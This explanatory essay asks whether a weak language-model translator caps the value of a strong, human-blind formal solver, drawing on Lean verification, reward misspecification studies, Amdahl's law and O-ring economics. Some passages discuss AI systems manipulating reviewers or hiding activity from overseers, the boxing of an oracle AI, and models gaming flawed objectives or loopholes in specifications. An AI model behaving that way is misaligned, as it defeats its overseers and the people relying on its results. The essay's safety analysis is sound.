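# Whether a Weak Translator Limits the Usefulness of a Strong Formal Solver

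## A translator, a formal solver and the work each does

A translator-solver pair is an AI system with two parts. The translator is a language model that turns a request in ordinary words into a formal problem, and later turns the formal answer back into something the person can use. A formal problem is written in a language with exact rules, so a machine can check any answer the solver proposes. The solver works only on the formal problem. It may have to prove a theorem, find values that satisfy a set of constraints, or search for the plan that scores best on a stated objective.

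The design interests people who work on AI safety because the translator and the solver can differ in power and knowledge. The solver can be very strong and also human-blind, meaning its makers train and run it without data about people, so it has no model of human minds or wishes. The translator has to know something about people, so the proposal keeps it weak. The rival design is the general agent, a single AI system that understands requests, solves problems and acts, and may call formal solvers as tools.

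Parts of this translator-solver pair already exist. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, works on problems that software has first translated from English into Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, and AlphaProof's reward in training depended on whether each attempt passed Lean's check. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a related system, AlphaGeometry2, drew on 300 million machine-verified geometry examples generated by a symbolic engine. This is close to training a solver without any human material. Working mathematicians have their own reasons to divide the work this way. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) proposes a team of AI agents in which a translator writes Lean statements with the proofs left blank and a separate solver fills them in.

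The strongest provers of 2026, however, are general models trained on human writing. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, its language model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the number theorist Levent Alpöge found a proof of the hypothesis while working with the same model. A solver of that strength trained without human writing is still hypothetical.

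### Why keep the solver blind and the translator weak

The argument for human-blindness dates from February 2019, when Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, published *Thoughts on Human Models*. They urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that do not model people.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers ask a very capable AI for a design, starting with invented city data, and get back plans that look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. They must then decide whether to go ahead. If the AI has a detailed model of what people approve of, the plans may look good because the AI has fitted them to the reviewers, who have only their own judgement to rely on. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about reviewers, their approval is better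 evidence that a plan is good. Kumar and Garrabrant call the second case an independent audit, and compare the first to a student who prepares by studying past tests. Some bias remains even in the second case, since engineers who keep debugging until something passes review are also selecting for whatever passes review. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not inside every computation.

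Their other worry relevant to the translator and solver is manipulation. Hiding activity from overseers, getting past security and persuading people are all much easier with a good model of human psychology, which predicts the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will miss. A solver without such a model would have to act without those predictions.

Kumar and Garrabrant ran no experiments. They said in their post that their arguments were not decisive and that they doubted such a system would be easy to put to good use. Blindness is also never complete, because even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them.

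The pair also departs from their request that people, or systems that do not model people, turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. A language model trained on human text inevitably models people, so the translator can reintroduce the danger that the design removes from the solver. The proposed remedy is to keep the translator weak, because testers can check more of what a weak model does and it is less able to deceive them without being caught.

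*AI that shouldn't work yet kind of does*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a translator paired with a formal solver. The solver, "ZFCbot", is trained only to prove theorems from the standard axioms of set theory and is then frozen. A language model learns to send it questions. The post imagines this language model as a vast collection of shallow rules for turning text into mathematical queries. People read the theorems it submits but skip the proofs, which are far longer. In the comments, one reader asked which system was more likely to develop goals of its own. Another answered that it was by far the language model, because it has to come up with the queries.

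An older version of the idea was proposed for different reasons. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recommended that safety researchers study "math oracles", systems that answer only mathematical questions, and judged that the language-based question answerers of the day were built in too many different ways to analyze rigorously. That objection fits today's language models less well, since most of them share one basic architecture. Their warning that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in a narrow oracle to mislead the person using it still applies.

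### One request in four steps

Suppose an engineer asks a translator paired with a formal solver, "Is there a best setting for this machine, or could we always get a little more output?" The machine's output varies smoothly as the operator turns a dial, which has a lowest and a highest position.

Before writing anything formal, the translator has to choose what to ask the solver. The engineer has not stated a theorem. The translator could ask whether a best setting exists, what it is, or how much the present setting loses at most, and the choice depends only on the engineer's purpose. Technical descriptions of such systems tend to begin after this step. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which deals with planning and optimisation, starts with a problem x already stated in words. The language model G produces a formal version p, sampled from G(·|x),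 and the solver S returns a result e = S(p). The notation does not cover where x came from. A commenter raised this difficulty in response to *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, an online list of uses for a machine that can settle any theorem. The list included beating the market, and the commenter replied that one would first have to know which theorem to prove, and that finding it would be the hard part.

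Suppose the translator settles on existence. It must then write the formal statement, for which it needs the extreme value theorem: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges, as the dial's range does. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three ways a machine might put this theorem into Lean. In the table, K is the set of permitted settings and f is the output.

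| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and nonempty; f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, and the theorem intended |
| B | K is compact; f is continuous on K | The same as in A | False if K is empty |
| C | The same as in A | For every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | True, trivially |

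Version A means that some setting does at least as well as all the others. Version B omits the requirement that at least one setting exists. The empty set is compact, so B implies that a set with no members has a best member, which makes B false. Version C swaps "there is" and "for every" in A, so it means that for each setting, some setting is at least as good. Each setting is at least as good as itself, so the proof takes one line (let x be y).

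Lean accepts all three as well-formed. At this stage it checks things like whether every symbol has a definition, whether f takes a real number and returns one, and whether "≤" stands between two numbers. A statement can pass these checks and still be false or pointless.

Like the English sentence, version B does not mention nonempty sets, so it is the more literal translation. Mathematicians leave the condition unsaid because they all take it for granted, but a faithful translator has to supply it. A translation is faithful when its formal meaning is what the person meant, and producing one takes some knowledge of people and their habits, even in pure mathematics.

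Mohammad and Sheikh try to define the notion exactly. They consider all the formal versions that competent mathematicians would accept for a given sentence. A candidate F is ε-faithful if, for a version I drawn from that collection, Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε, meaning that the background theory T proves F equivalent to nearly all of the acceptable versions. Taken literally, this definition accepts version C, because T proves both A and C, and a theory that proves two statements also proves that each implies the other. Their software limits each proof search to 30 seconds, which reduces the problem for theorems that are hard to prove, but logical equivalence alone does not ensure that two statements mean the same thing.

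The next step is solving, the only step where the solver's strength helps. Any modern prover could prove version A, since the extreme value theorem is textbook material. A good solver would fail to prove B and might return the empty set as a counterexample, but it would prove C at once.

The last step is the read-back, in which the translator tells the engineer what the solver solved and what the answer means. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that a solver's certificate covers a formula but not the sentence that the user reads. If the solver has proved C and the translator reports that a best setting exists, the report happens to be true, because A is also true. But suppose that, on a slightly different machine, output rises with speed and the rules permit any speed below the limit but not the limit itself. No best setting exists, since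 a slightly higher speed is always available, yet C's conclusion still holds and its one-line proof still works. The translator's report would then be false even though the solver's proof was valid.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

Lean's assurance depends on the kernel, a small core program that only checks proofs. The Lean Language Reference explains that the tools that search for proofs can be arbitrarily complex or faulty, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The pair's designers can therefore tolerate a solver whose workings nobody understands. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the reference's official guide to checking proofs, states that Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

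The guide recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from a source that may be hostile, such as an unaligned AI. A trusted party writes a "challenge" file containing the statement with its proof left blank, and the untrusted party submits a solution. Comparator then confirms that the statement in the solution exactly matches the one in the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the configured kernels accept it. This arrangement closely fits the translator-solver pair, with the solver as the untrusted party. But the guide lists human error in the challenge file as a remaining risk, and in the pair a weak language model writes that file.

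The largest test of this machinery was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds: dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, several separate checkers had accepted the proof, and the Lean statement itself was correct. For the last, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. This was a favourable case for translation because the conjecture is short, famous and over 160 years old, whereas the engineer's problem has no vetted statement in a library.

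The checkers have had faults too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that could let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even under comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Engineers can reduce this risk by using more and better checkers, but checkers cannot detect that the translator wrote C instead of A.

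Outside mathematics, the statement is often a specification, a formal account of what a program, design or plan must do, and its errors can be harder to see. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by practitioners of formal proof, describes someone who proves that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's behaviour, but uses definitions that assume the program eventually stops. The proof is valid, but it is nearly worthless for a program that may run forever.

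### Weak, strong and useful

A strong solver is one that settles formal problems beyond the reach of people and other systems, and "strong" refers only to this ability. A weak translator is one that its makers keep well below the best general models of its time in understanding and planning, for the sake of trust. It might still be very reliable over a narrow range of requests, and because weakness is relative, next year's weak translator may outdo this year's best model. Useful capability is the value, to the people who ask, of the requests that the translator and solver together carry through correctly from first words to read-back, so proving theorems that nobody needs adds nothing to it. The translation ceiling is the most value that the pair can deliver with a given translator, however strong the solver becomes.

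People who say that a translator "limits" a solver may mean any of three things. The pair may give wrong answers, as when version C is mistaken for version A. It may give few answers, because the translator declines whatever it cannot formalise with confidence or because the solver fails. Or it may answer correctly and often but not be asked the right questions, as when the engineer learns that a best setting exists but not what it is. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a translator that refuses every doubtful request will rarely be wrong, but it will leave most of its users without an answer.

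There are three main views of this design. Some hold that translation limits it, so beyond some point a stronger solver doesn't help unless the translator also improves. Others hold that a modest translator is enough, because stating a problem is usually far easier than solving it, and solving a few well-chosen problems would be very valuable. A third view is that the limit is real and can be raised, but only by a translator that understands people and the world so well that it is itself a general AI, with the dangers that separating translator from solver was meant to avoid.

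## How the usefulness of the pair depends on each part

The three views can share the same arithmetic, and they differ over the numbers that go into it. Suppose people bring the pair a list of tasks. Task i has value vᵢ if the pair carries it through correctly. Let tᵢ be the chance that the translator states the task faithfully, sᵢ the chance that the solver then solves it, and rᵢ the chance that the translator then reads the answer back correctly. The usefulness of the pair is

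U = Σ vᵢ × tᵢ × sᵢ × rᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the tasks. The formula is an illustration, and so are the numbers in the examples below. For a single task worth 100, with t = 0.8, s = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the pair's usefulness is 36.

### A ceiling is different from diminishing returns

As the solver approaches perfection, every sᵢ approaches 1 and U approaches Σ vᵢ × tᵢ × rᵢ. This sum is the translation ceiling, which is 72 in the single-task example.

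Below the ceiling, though, improving the solver still helps. Raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1 × v × t × r, which is 7.2 in the example, whether s goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.9. A poor translator makes each gain proportionally smaller, but the gains don't shrink as the solver improves. A ceiling therefore doesn't imply that each improvement in the solver adds less than the last, and someone can accept that there is a ceiling and still think that the next year of work should go into the solver.

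Diminishing returns can also come from the solver itself, because the formula uses its chance of success, s, which is different from its strength. Ten times the computing power might raise s from 0.2 to 0.6 on one set of problems but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on another, where the gain would be small even with a perfect translator.

### Three kinds of task

Suppose the tasks are worth 100 in total and fall into three groups. The first group, worth 10 in total, is already formal, such as a conjecture whose Lean statement experts have vetted. The translator only has to pass these tasks on, so its chance of a faithful translation is 1. The second group, worth 30, is easy to state, such as a timetable with clear rules, and the chance is 0.9. The third group, worth 60, is hard to state, such as a street plan that residents will enjoy living with, and the chance is 0.2. The solver succeeds half the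 time on each group, and the read-back is always right.

The table compares this pair with three improved ones. The better translator has chances of 1, 0.95 and 0.5.

| Kind of task | Value | Starting pair | Perfect solver | Better translator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already formal | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Easy to state | 30 | 13.5 | 27 | 14.25 | 28.5 |
| Hard to state | 60 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
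| All | 100 | 24.5 | 49 | 34.25 | 68.5 |

Perfecting the solver doubles the pair's usefulness, even though most of the value is in tasks that the translator usually gets wrong. No further gain can then come from the solver, and the pair still delivers less than half of what people wanted. With the perfect solver, the better translator adds 19.5, twice the 9.75 it added with the original solver.

If the values are swapped, so that the formal tasks are worth 60 and the hard-to-state ones 10, the starting pair delivers 44.5. A perfect solver raises this to 89, and the better translator then adds only 4.5. If each group were worth the same, the ceiling would be 70. The translator's skill is the same in all three cases, and the ceiling ranges from 49 to 89 only because the value is distributed differently. How much a weak translator limits the pair therefore depends heavily on whether the most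 valuable tasks are also the hardest to state.

### The cost of errors that nobody notices

So far a failure has counted as zero usefulness. That is about right for the false version B of the extreme value theorem, which only leaves the engineer without an answer. But the trivial version C can do harm, because the engineer may act on its proof.

Such errors also occur in software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security programs that AI coding agents wrote and proved correct. One was an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. One of its routines packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The prover verified every proof obligation, and the smallest version passed its tests. The developers found the mistake only when they compared the larger versions with known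 correct outputs. Many requests to a translator-solver pair would have no known correct outputs to check against.

Let c be the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If the solver always returns something and the read-back is sound, using the pair on a task is worth t × v − (1 − t) × c on average. This is positive only when

t > c / (v + c).

When an error loses as much as a success gains, the translator has to be right more than half the time. If a better machine setting is worth £1,000 and a bad one wrecks a machine worth £99,000, the translator has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same rule to exam-style tests of language models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the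 penalty is nine points. Putting v = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the inequality gives a threshold of t.

Whether a stronger solver helps or hurts depends on the threshold. If the solver is equally likely to return an answer to a faithful statement and to a flawed one, each task contributes s × (t × v − (1 − t) × c). A stronger solver therefore increases the gain when the bracketed term is positive and the loss when it is negative. In the three-task example, suppose an error loses as much as a success gains. The hard-to-state tasks then contribute −18 with the starting solver and −36 with the perfect one. The total goes from −1 to −2, so doubling the solver's success rate doubles the loss. If the translator declined all the hard-to-state tasks, the total would instead go from 17 to 34. Refusal turns the loss into a gain in this example, but it lowers the most the pair could achieve and requires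 a translator that can identify which requests it is likely to get wrong.

In practice, flawed and faithful statements are not equally hard to prove. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, along with their variants. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that nothing can satisfy the assumptions. These counts are not error rates, because one problem can appear in several variants. Some defects made a problem trivial and others made it impossible. After the problems were corrected, the provers' scores rose in some cases and fell in others.

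This matters for the threshold, because people act only on the answers they receive. Let s′ be the chance that the solver returns an answer to a flawed statement. The share of returned answers that rest on a faithful statement is

t × s / (t × s + (1 − t) × s′).

With t = 0.8, s = 0.3 and s′ = 0.6, two thirds of the returned answers are sound, even though four fifths of the translations are. The share of sound answers has to exceed c/(v + c). A better solver can raise that share. If s rises to 0.9 while s′ stays at 0.6, it reaches 86 per cent. So when any prover could solve the flawed statements, a stronger solver makes the returned answers more trustworthy.

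### How a stronger solver finds the loophole

A prover needs no strength to exploit some loopholes in a translation. *Sage* (2026) gives the example of the question "Is there a whole number n with property P?" A translator that doesn't know the answer may try to stay neutral by writing "either there is such an n or there is not". This is true for any P by the law of excluded middle, so a prover can prove it in one step without determining whether such an n exists.

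Exploiting other loopholes takes ability, particularly when the formal problem is to optimise an objective. Suppose the translator asks for the factory schedule with the highest output but leaves out wear on the machines. A weak solver may find a schedule slightly better than the present one, with slightly more wear. A strong solver searches many more schedules, and if the best scores come from running the machines until they break, it will find those schedules. A human-blind solver also has no information that people care about the machines, so it cannot add the missing condition.

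Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with systems that learn by trial and error. They wrote nine flawed objectives for simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood sugar control and a video game, and trained models of widely different sizes on them. In five of the nine cases, larger models scored lower on the true objective. In one of these, cars join a motorway from a ramp. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the flawed objective rewards high average speed. Small models let their car merge, which slows the others a little. Larger models stop the car on the ramp permanently, which raises the average speed because most cars are already on the motorway, but the passengers on the ramp never arrive. In four of the five cases the change was sudden, so results from smaller models gave little warning.

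In the other four cases the true score did not fall. In the video game, a larger model rewarded for surviving without shooting also flew better and earned more points under the real scoring. An imperfect objective can therefore be good enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest reason, which is that an objective equal to the true one plus a constant ranks every option correctly, so no amount of optimisation can do harm. Optimisation can do harm when the error is largest for the options it favours. The same paper cites work from 2025 on models that choose among many sampled answers, in which the true score may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover.

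A theoretical result points to the severe end of this range. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an agent that picks the course of action that scores best on a written objective that differs from people's true preferences. They prove that, under certain conditions on how much the objective conveys about those preferences, a sufficiently capable agent does far worse than one acting at random. In their example of a coding agent for an electricity grid, random actions do little damage because they would hardly get one change accepted into the software. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. If these conditions held for a translator-solver pair, each translator would have a best solver strength, and a solver stronger than that would make the pair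 worse. However, the result assumes that the agent carries out its plan. If the solver instead returns the plan for people to read, they have a chance to notice that it would destroy the machines.

### Amdahl's law and the seL4 kernel

The idea that one slow part limits a whole system is familiar from computer engineering. Amdahl (1967) argued against expecting very large gains from using many processors in parallel. About 40 per cent of executed instructions were data housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was "wasted" unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much.

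The paper has no equation, but later writers put the argument into one. If a fraction f of the work cannot speed up and the rest runs N times faster, then

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N).

If stating problems and reading answers back takes a share f of the total effort, and a faster solver speeds up the rest by a factor of N, the speedup of the whole job stays below 1/f however large N becomes. Returns on solver speed diminish from the start. With f = 0.05, a tenfold faster solver makes the whole job about 7 times faster, a hundredfold faster one about 17 times, and an infinitely fast one 20 times.

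A real value of f comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer). Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code does what a formal specification requires. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the usual figures of 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years to prove it correct. Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is vastly easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. However, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 took "years of expert work on specification before a single proof mattered".

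The developers' effort figures mostly support Kleppmann. The abstract specification, which describes what the kernel must do, took about four person-months. A second, more detailed specification took three more person-months, spent on a tool that converts a working prototype into the proof assistant's language. Building that prototype, including the kernel's design and documentation, took about two person-years. Of the 20 person-years of proof work, about nine went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Amdahl's law gives the following limits, depending on what one counts.

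| Counted as specification | Effort (person-years) | Proof effort (person-years) | Specification share | Greatest speedup from instant proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.33 | 20 | 1.6% | 61 times |
| Abstract specification | 0.33 | 11 | 2.9% | 34 times |
| Both specifications | 0.58 | 11 | 5% | 20 times |
| Both, plus design and prototype | 2.58 | 11 | 19% | 5 times |

Only the last row comes to "years", and it counts the design of the kernel as specification. Invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation, belong on the solver's side. Finding them takes insight into what the kernel is doing, but they are steps toward the theorem, the proof assistant checks them, and a strong solver could look for them by itself. Counting them as specification would also give a large number, because they took about 80 per cent of the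 eight person-years spent on the first stage of the proof.

Tolmach and Klaus do have a point that specifications are hard to get right. The developers wrote the abstract specification in the same phase as the first stage of the proof. That stage led them to make about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half of these changes dealt with bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. The four person-month figure may exclude much of this repair work. A proof attempt can evidently expose mistakes in what it is meant to prove, which bears on whether a solver can correct its translator.

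Even so, the seL4 figures measure the time of experts who knew both kernels and formal logic. Amdahl's law compares durations and assumes that each part is done correctly. A weak translator might write 4,900 lines of specification, the length of seL4's, in an hour and get them wrong. Then f would be tiny, but the pair would still be useless. The small share of time spent on specification is good evidence that proof took most of the effort, but much weaker evidence that specification is easy enough for a weak model.

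Amdahl's argument also assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people give bigger problems to faster machines. At Sandia National Laboratories, his team ran three programs with sequential fractions of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the team reported more than 1,000 times because they had enlarged the problems and the sequential part had hardly grown. Similarly, people could give a strong solver harder problems without adding much work for the translator. This would probably happen in mathematics, since a very hard conjecture can be as short as an easy one. In engineering, the translator's work would grow with the problem, because a bigger software system usually needs a longer specification.

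### O-rings and weak links

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) gives an economic model closer to the usefulness formula. Production consists of n tasks, and the quality qᵢ of each task is the average share of the product's value that remains after it. Output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so one bad task can spoil the work of all the others. The theory is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other parts. For a single request to the pair, the tasks are translation, solution and read-back, with qualities t, s and r.

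Kremer's main result depends on improvements in one task adding more output when the other tasks go well. In the formula for the pair, a small improvement in t is worth v × s × r, which grows with s, so the better translator was worth twice as much next to a perfect solver. In Kremer's economy, firms whose other workers are excellent bid the most for one more excellent worker, and people of similar skill end up working together. By the same reasoning, the owner of a very strong solver has the most to gain from a strong translator. The safety case for the pair depends on that owner keeping the translator weak, despite a financial incentive to improve it that grows as the solver gets better.

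Kremer also looked at tasks done in sequence, where late mistakes destroy more valuable work than early ones, so a good firm puts its best people on the last stages. In his model, workers can spot a defective item before they spend effort on it. In the pair, an error in the read-back likewise wastes a finished solution, but an unfaithful statement can pass through the solver and the read-back unnoticed, so the first stage needs as much care as the last.

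The quality of the translation may depend on how strong the solver is. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. If a solver had saved the seL4 team most of its 20 person-years, some of that time could have gone into checking the specification. The ceiling on the pair's usefulness would then rise without a better translator, provided that people could do the extra checking and did it.

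Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a stricter model, in which total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1.

Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If every task but one had infinite output, Y would equal the output of the remaining task, called the weak link. With two tasks and σ = ½, the formula becomes 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Returns to improving one task then shrink from the beginning, whereas in the O-ring product they hold steady until the task's quality reaches its maximum. The O-ring product fits the pair's chance of getting a given request right, but the number of requests the pair completes in a month behaves more like a weak link, since a solver that finishes in seconds has to wait for the translator's next statement.

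Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if the set of automated tasks in the United States had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines went on improving, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023 (growth in output beyond what extra labour and capital explain). Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. The comparison with the pair is loose, but it suggests that the pair's usefulness depends on how many new kinds of request the translator can bring to the solver, as well as on how well the solver does on today's formal problems. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) similarly observes that computers used in research invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

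How much weak links limit growth is disputed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' large ones to different assumptions about this. Jones and Tonetti's projections depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

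## The case that translation sets the limit

People who think translation sets the limit believe that the most valuable requests are also the hardest to state. They think the problems that arrive already formal are few or minor, and that almost everything else depends on working out what to ask.

### A box that only proves theorems

An early version of this view appears in a dialogue about the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, an imaginary machine that proves theorems from the standard axioms of set theory. Two characters, Alice and Bob, reach the design by trying to make an AI safe. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions, and Bob replies that even its answers could do harm if its makers got its goals wrong. Alice then seals the machine in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, withholds all information about people and limits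 its answers to a few bits. Bob still sees ways for it to cause trouble, so Alice proposes that it output only proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A checker reads each proof and reports 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the checker.

Bob agrees that this might work, but says that the machine is now useless. His group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hardly ever has a theorem that it wants to prove and cannot settle, and he says that when this has happened, it has lasted perhaps a week. If the group had owned the machine from the start, he says, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but its own would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems. Alice then offers to let the machine suggest theorems too. Bob withdraws his approval, because a machine that chooses what to prove about AI designs could influence how people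 build the next AI.

So for Bob, safety requires that the questions come from outside the solver, and finding them is most of the work. In a translator-solver pair, much of that work falls to the translator, which the designers keep weak.

But Bob's standard is demanding. He wants a single achievement that would protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, and he dismisses ordinary scientific progress as one more contribution among many. If the standard were useful capability, advancing several branches of mathematics by decades would be an enormous gain.

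His evidence also comes from one young field where researchers are still looking for basic definitions. Older fields have long lists of open problems that are already stated. The question of whether the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down goes back to a 1934 paper and became a Clay Millennium Prize Problem in 2000. Software has a backlog too. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, which does formal verification for clients, lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels as naturally suited to formal specification. These systems are critical to security, and almost none in use today has a proof of correctness.

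The translator has little to do for problems like these, so Bob's argument fails wherever there is a backlog of them. But a strong solver clears a backlog quickly. The Galois essay predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, engineers will soon verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

### Who writes the specification

Kumar and Garrabrant raised a similar difficulty against their own proposal. A human-blind system does without human preferences, which are a direct source of information about what would be useful. They could not see an obvious route to a better future from a machine that excels at proving theorems or at manufacturing things atom by atom. Giving everyone, or only a few people, access to such a machine would not by itself bring about what those people value.

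Someone has to turn each vague wish into a formal task, and the mass transit example shows how much that involves. Suppose a city asks for a good transit system and the translator writes, "Minimise the average journey time of passengers, within this budget." A perfect solver might cancel the buses to a remote district, because people who no longer travel don't count towards the average. The translator could add that every home must have a stop within 500 metres, but the solver might then serve the remote stops with one bus a day, at three in the morning. To rule out plans like these, the translator has to know what residents would mind.

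Kumar and Garrabrant observe that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. This is one reason researchers have moved towards indirect specifications, which leave the machine to work out more of the task. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling people.

People could write the specifications themselves, as the seL4 team did, but then skilled people's time becomes the limit. Pairing a weak translator with a strong solver leaves the job to the translator, so the weaker part is the only one that can supply what the solver lacks.

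However, a translation need not be fully automatic or right the first time. A translator could draft the transit specification, and planners could read it, notice the missing night buses and send it back. Kleppmann expects AI agents to help people write specifications for software and thinks the loss of subtleties in translation "seems like a manageable risk". That is a guess about software, whose developers are used to exact rules. Transit planners might find a formal specification much harder to review. The transit example is also unusually social, and a specification for a bridge that must carry a given load has less room for unstated wishes.

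### How many bits a request needs

A critic of Kumar and Garrabrant's post expressed the difficulty as a counting argument. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of remaining possibilities.

Suppose a town must make ten yes-or-no choices about its buses, such as whether to run them at night and whether to route them through the market square. These choices allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks. If the residents want exactly one of them, the solver needs ten correct answers to identify it.

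| Correct answers passed on | Networks that still fit | Chance that a random pick is the one wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

A stronger solver does not change these figures. If the translator passes on seven answers, a perfect solver can find all eight remaining networks at once, but it cannot determine which one is correct, because the three missing bits are information about the residents that the translator did not pass on.

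The bits must also be right. If the translator gets the answer about night buses wrong, the solver discards the half of the list that contains the network that people want, and later correct answers cannot bring it back. The critic's example was a rule that an AI should have little effect on the world. The rule carries a few useful bits if a system treats it as a mild preference, but a system that treated it as a complete account of what people want would never do anything.

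A more careful version of the argument allows some options to be more likely than others from the start. The average number of bits needed is then roughly the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. Suppose half of all similar towns choose one network, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 1,023. For a translator with this information, H falls from 10 bits to about 6. Knowledge of people can therefore replace some of the information in the request, and a translator that lacks it has to ask more questions or guess more often.

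The critic concluded that the most useful AI systems will be those that get the most bits of information about what people want and interpret them correctly. Such systems will understand people very well, which brings back the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. Systems with less of this information will hit a performance limit in some areas. The critic compared the Siri of 2019, which probably ran on fixed rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. The only systems the critic thought might be useful without modelling people were tools that work from formal specifications, and even these would have a performance limit. The critic also doubted that developers could do without the lost performance.

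The argument explains why there is a limit but does not show how high it is, which depends on how specific people's preferences are. If the residents would be equally happy with any of 128 networks, three bits are enough to reach one of them. Anyone who wants a proof of a stated conjecture will accept any valid proof. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and its Lean proof ran to 17 million lines. Choosing those lines required no information about what anyone wanted. Physics and much of engineering are closer to this case than sales or marketing.

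Some bits also matter more than others. The town might care more about whether the buses reach the hospital than about the other nine choices together, and a translator that passed on only that answer would provide most of the benefit. Counting bits therefore supports a low limit on the solver's usefulness only for tasks where people have many separate wishes and each one matters.

### A definition that no machine can always check

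In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that faithful translation also faces a mathematical barrier. They study autoformalisation, in which a machine translates ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements. They document mismatches between OpenAI's written Navier-Stokes proof and its Lean version, but their general result rests on an invented textbook passage.

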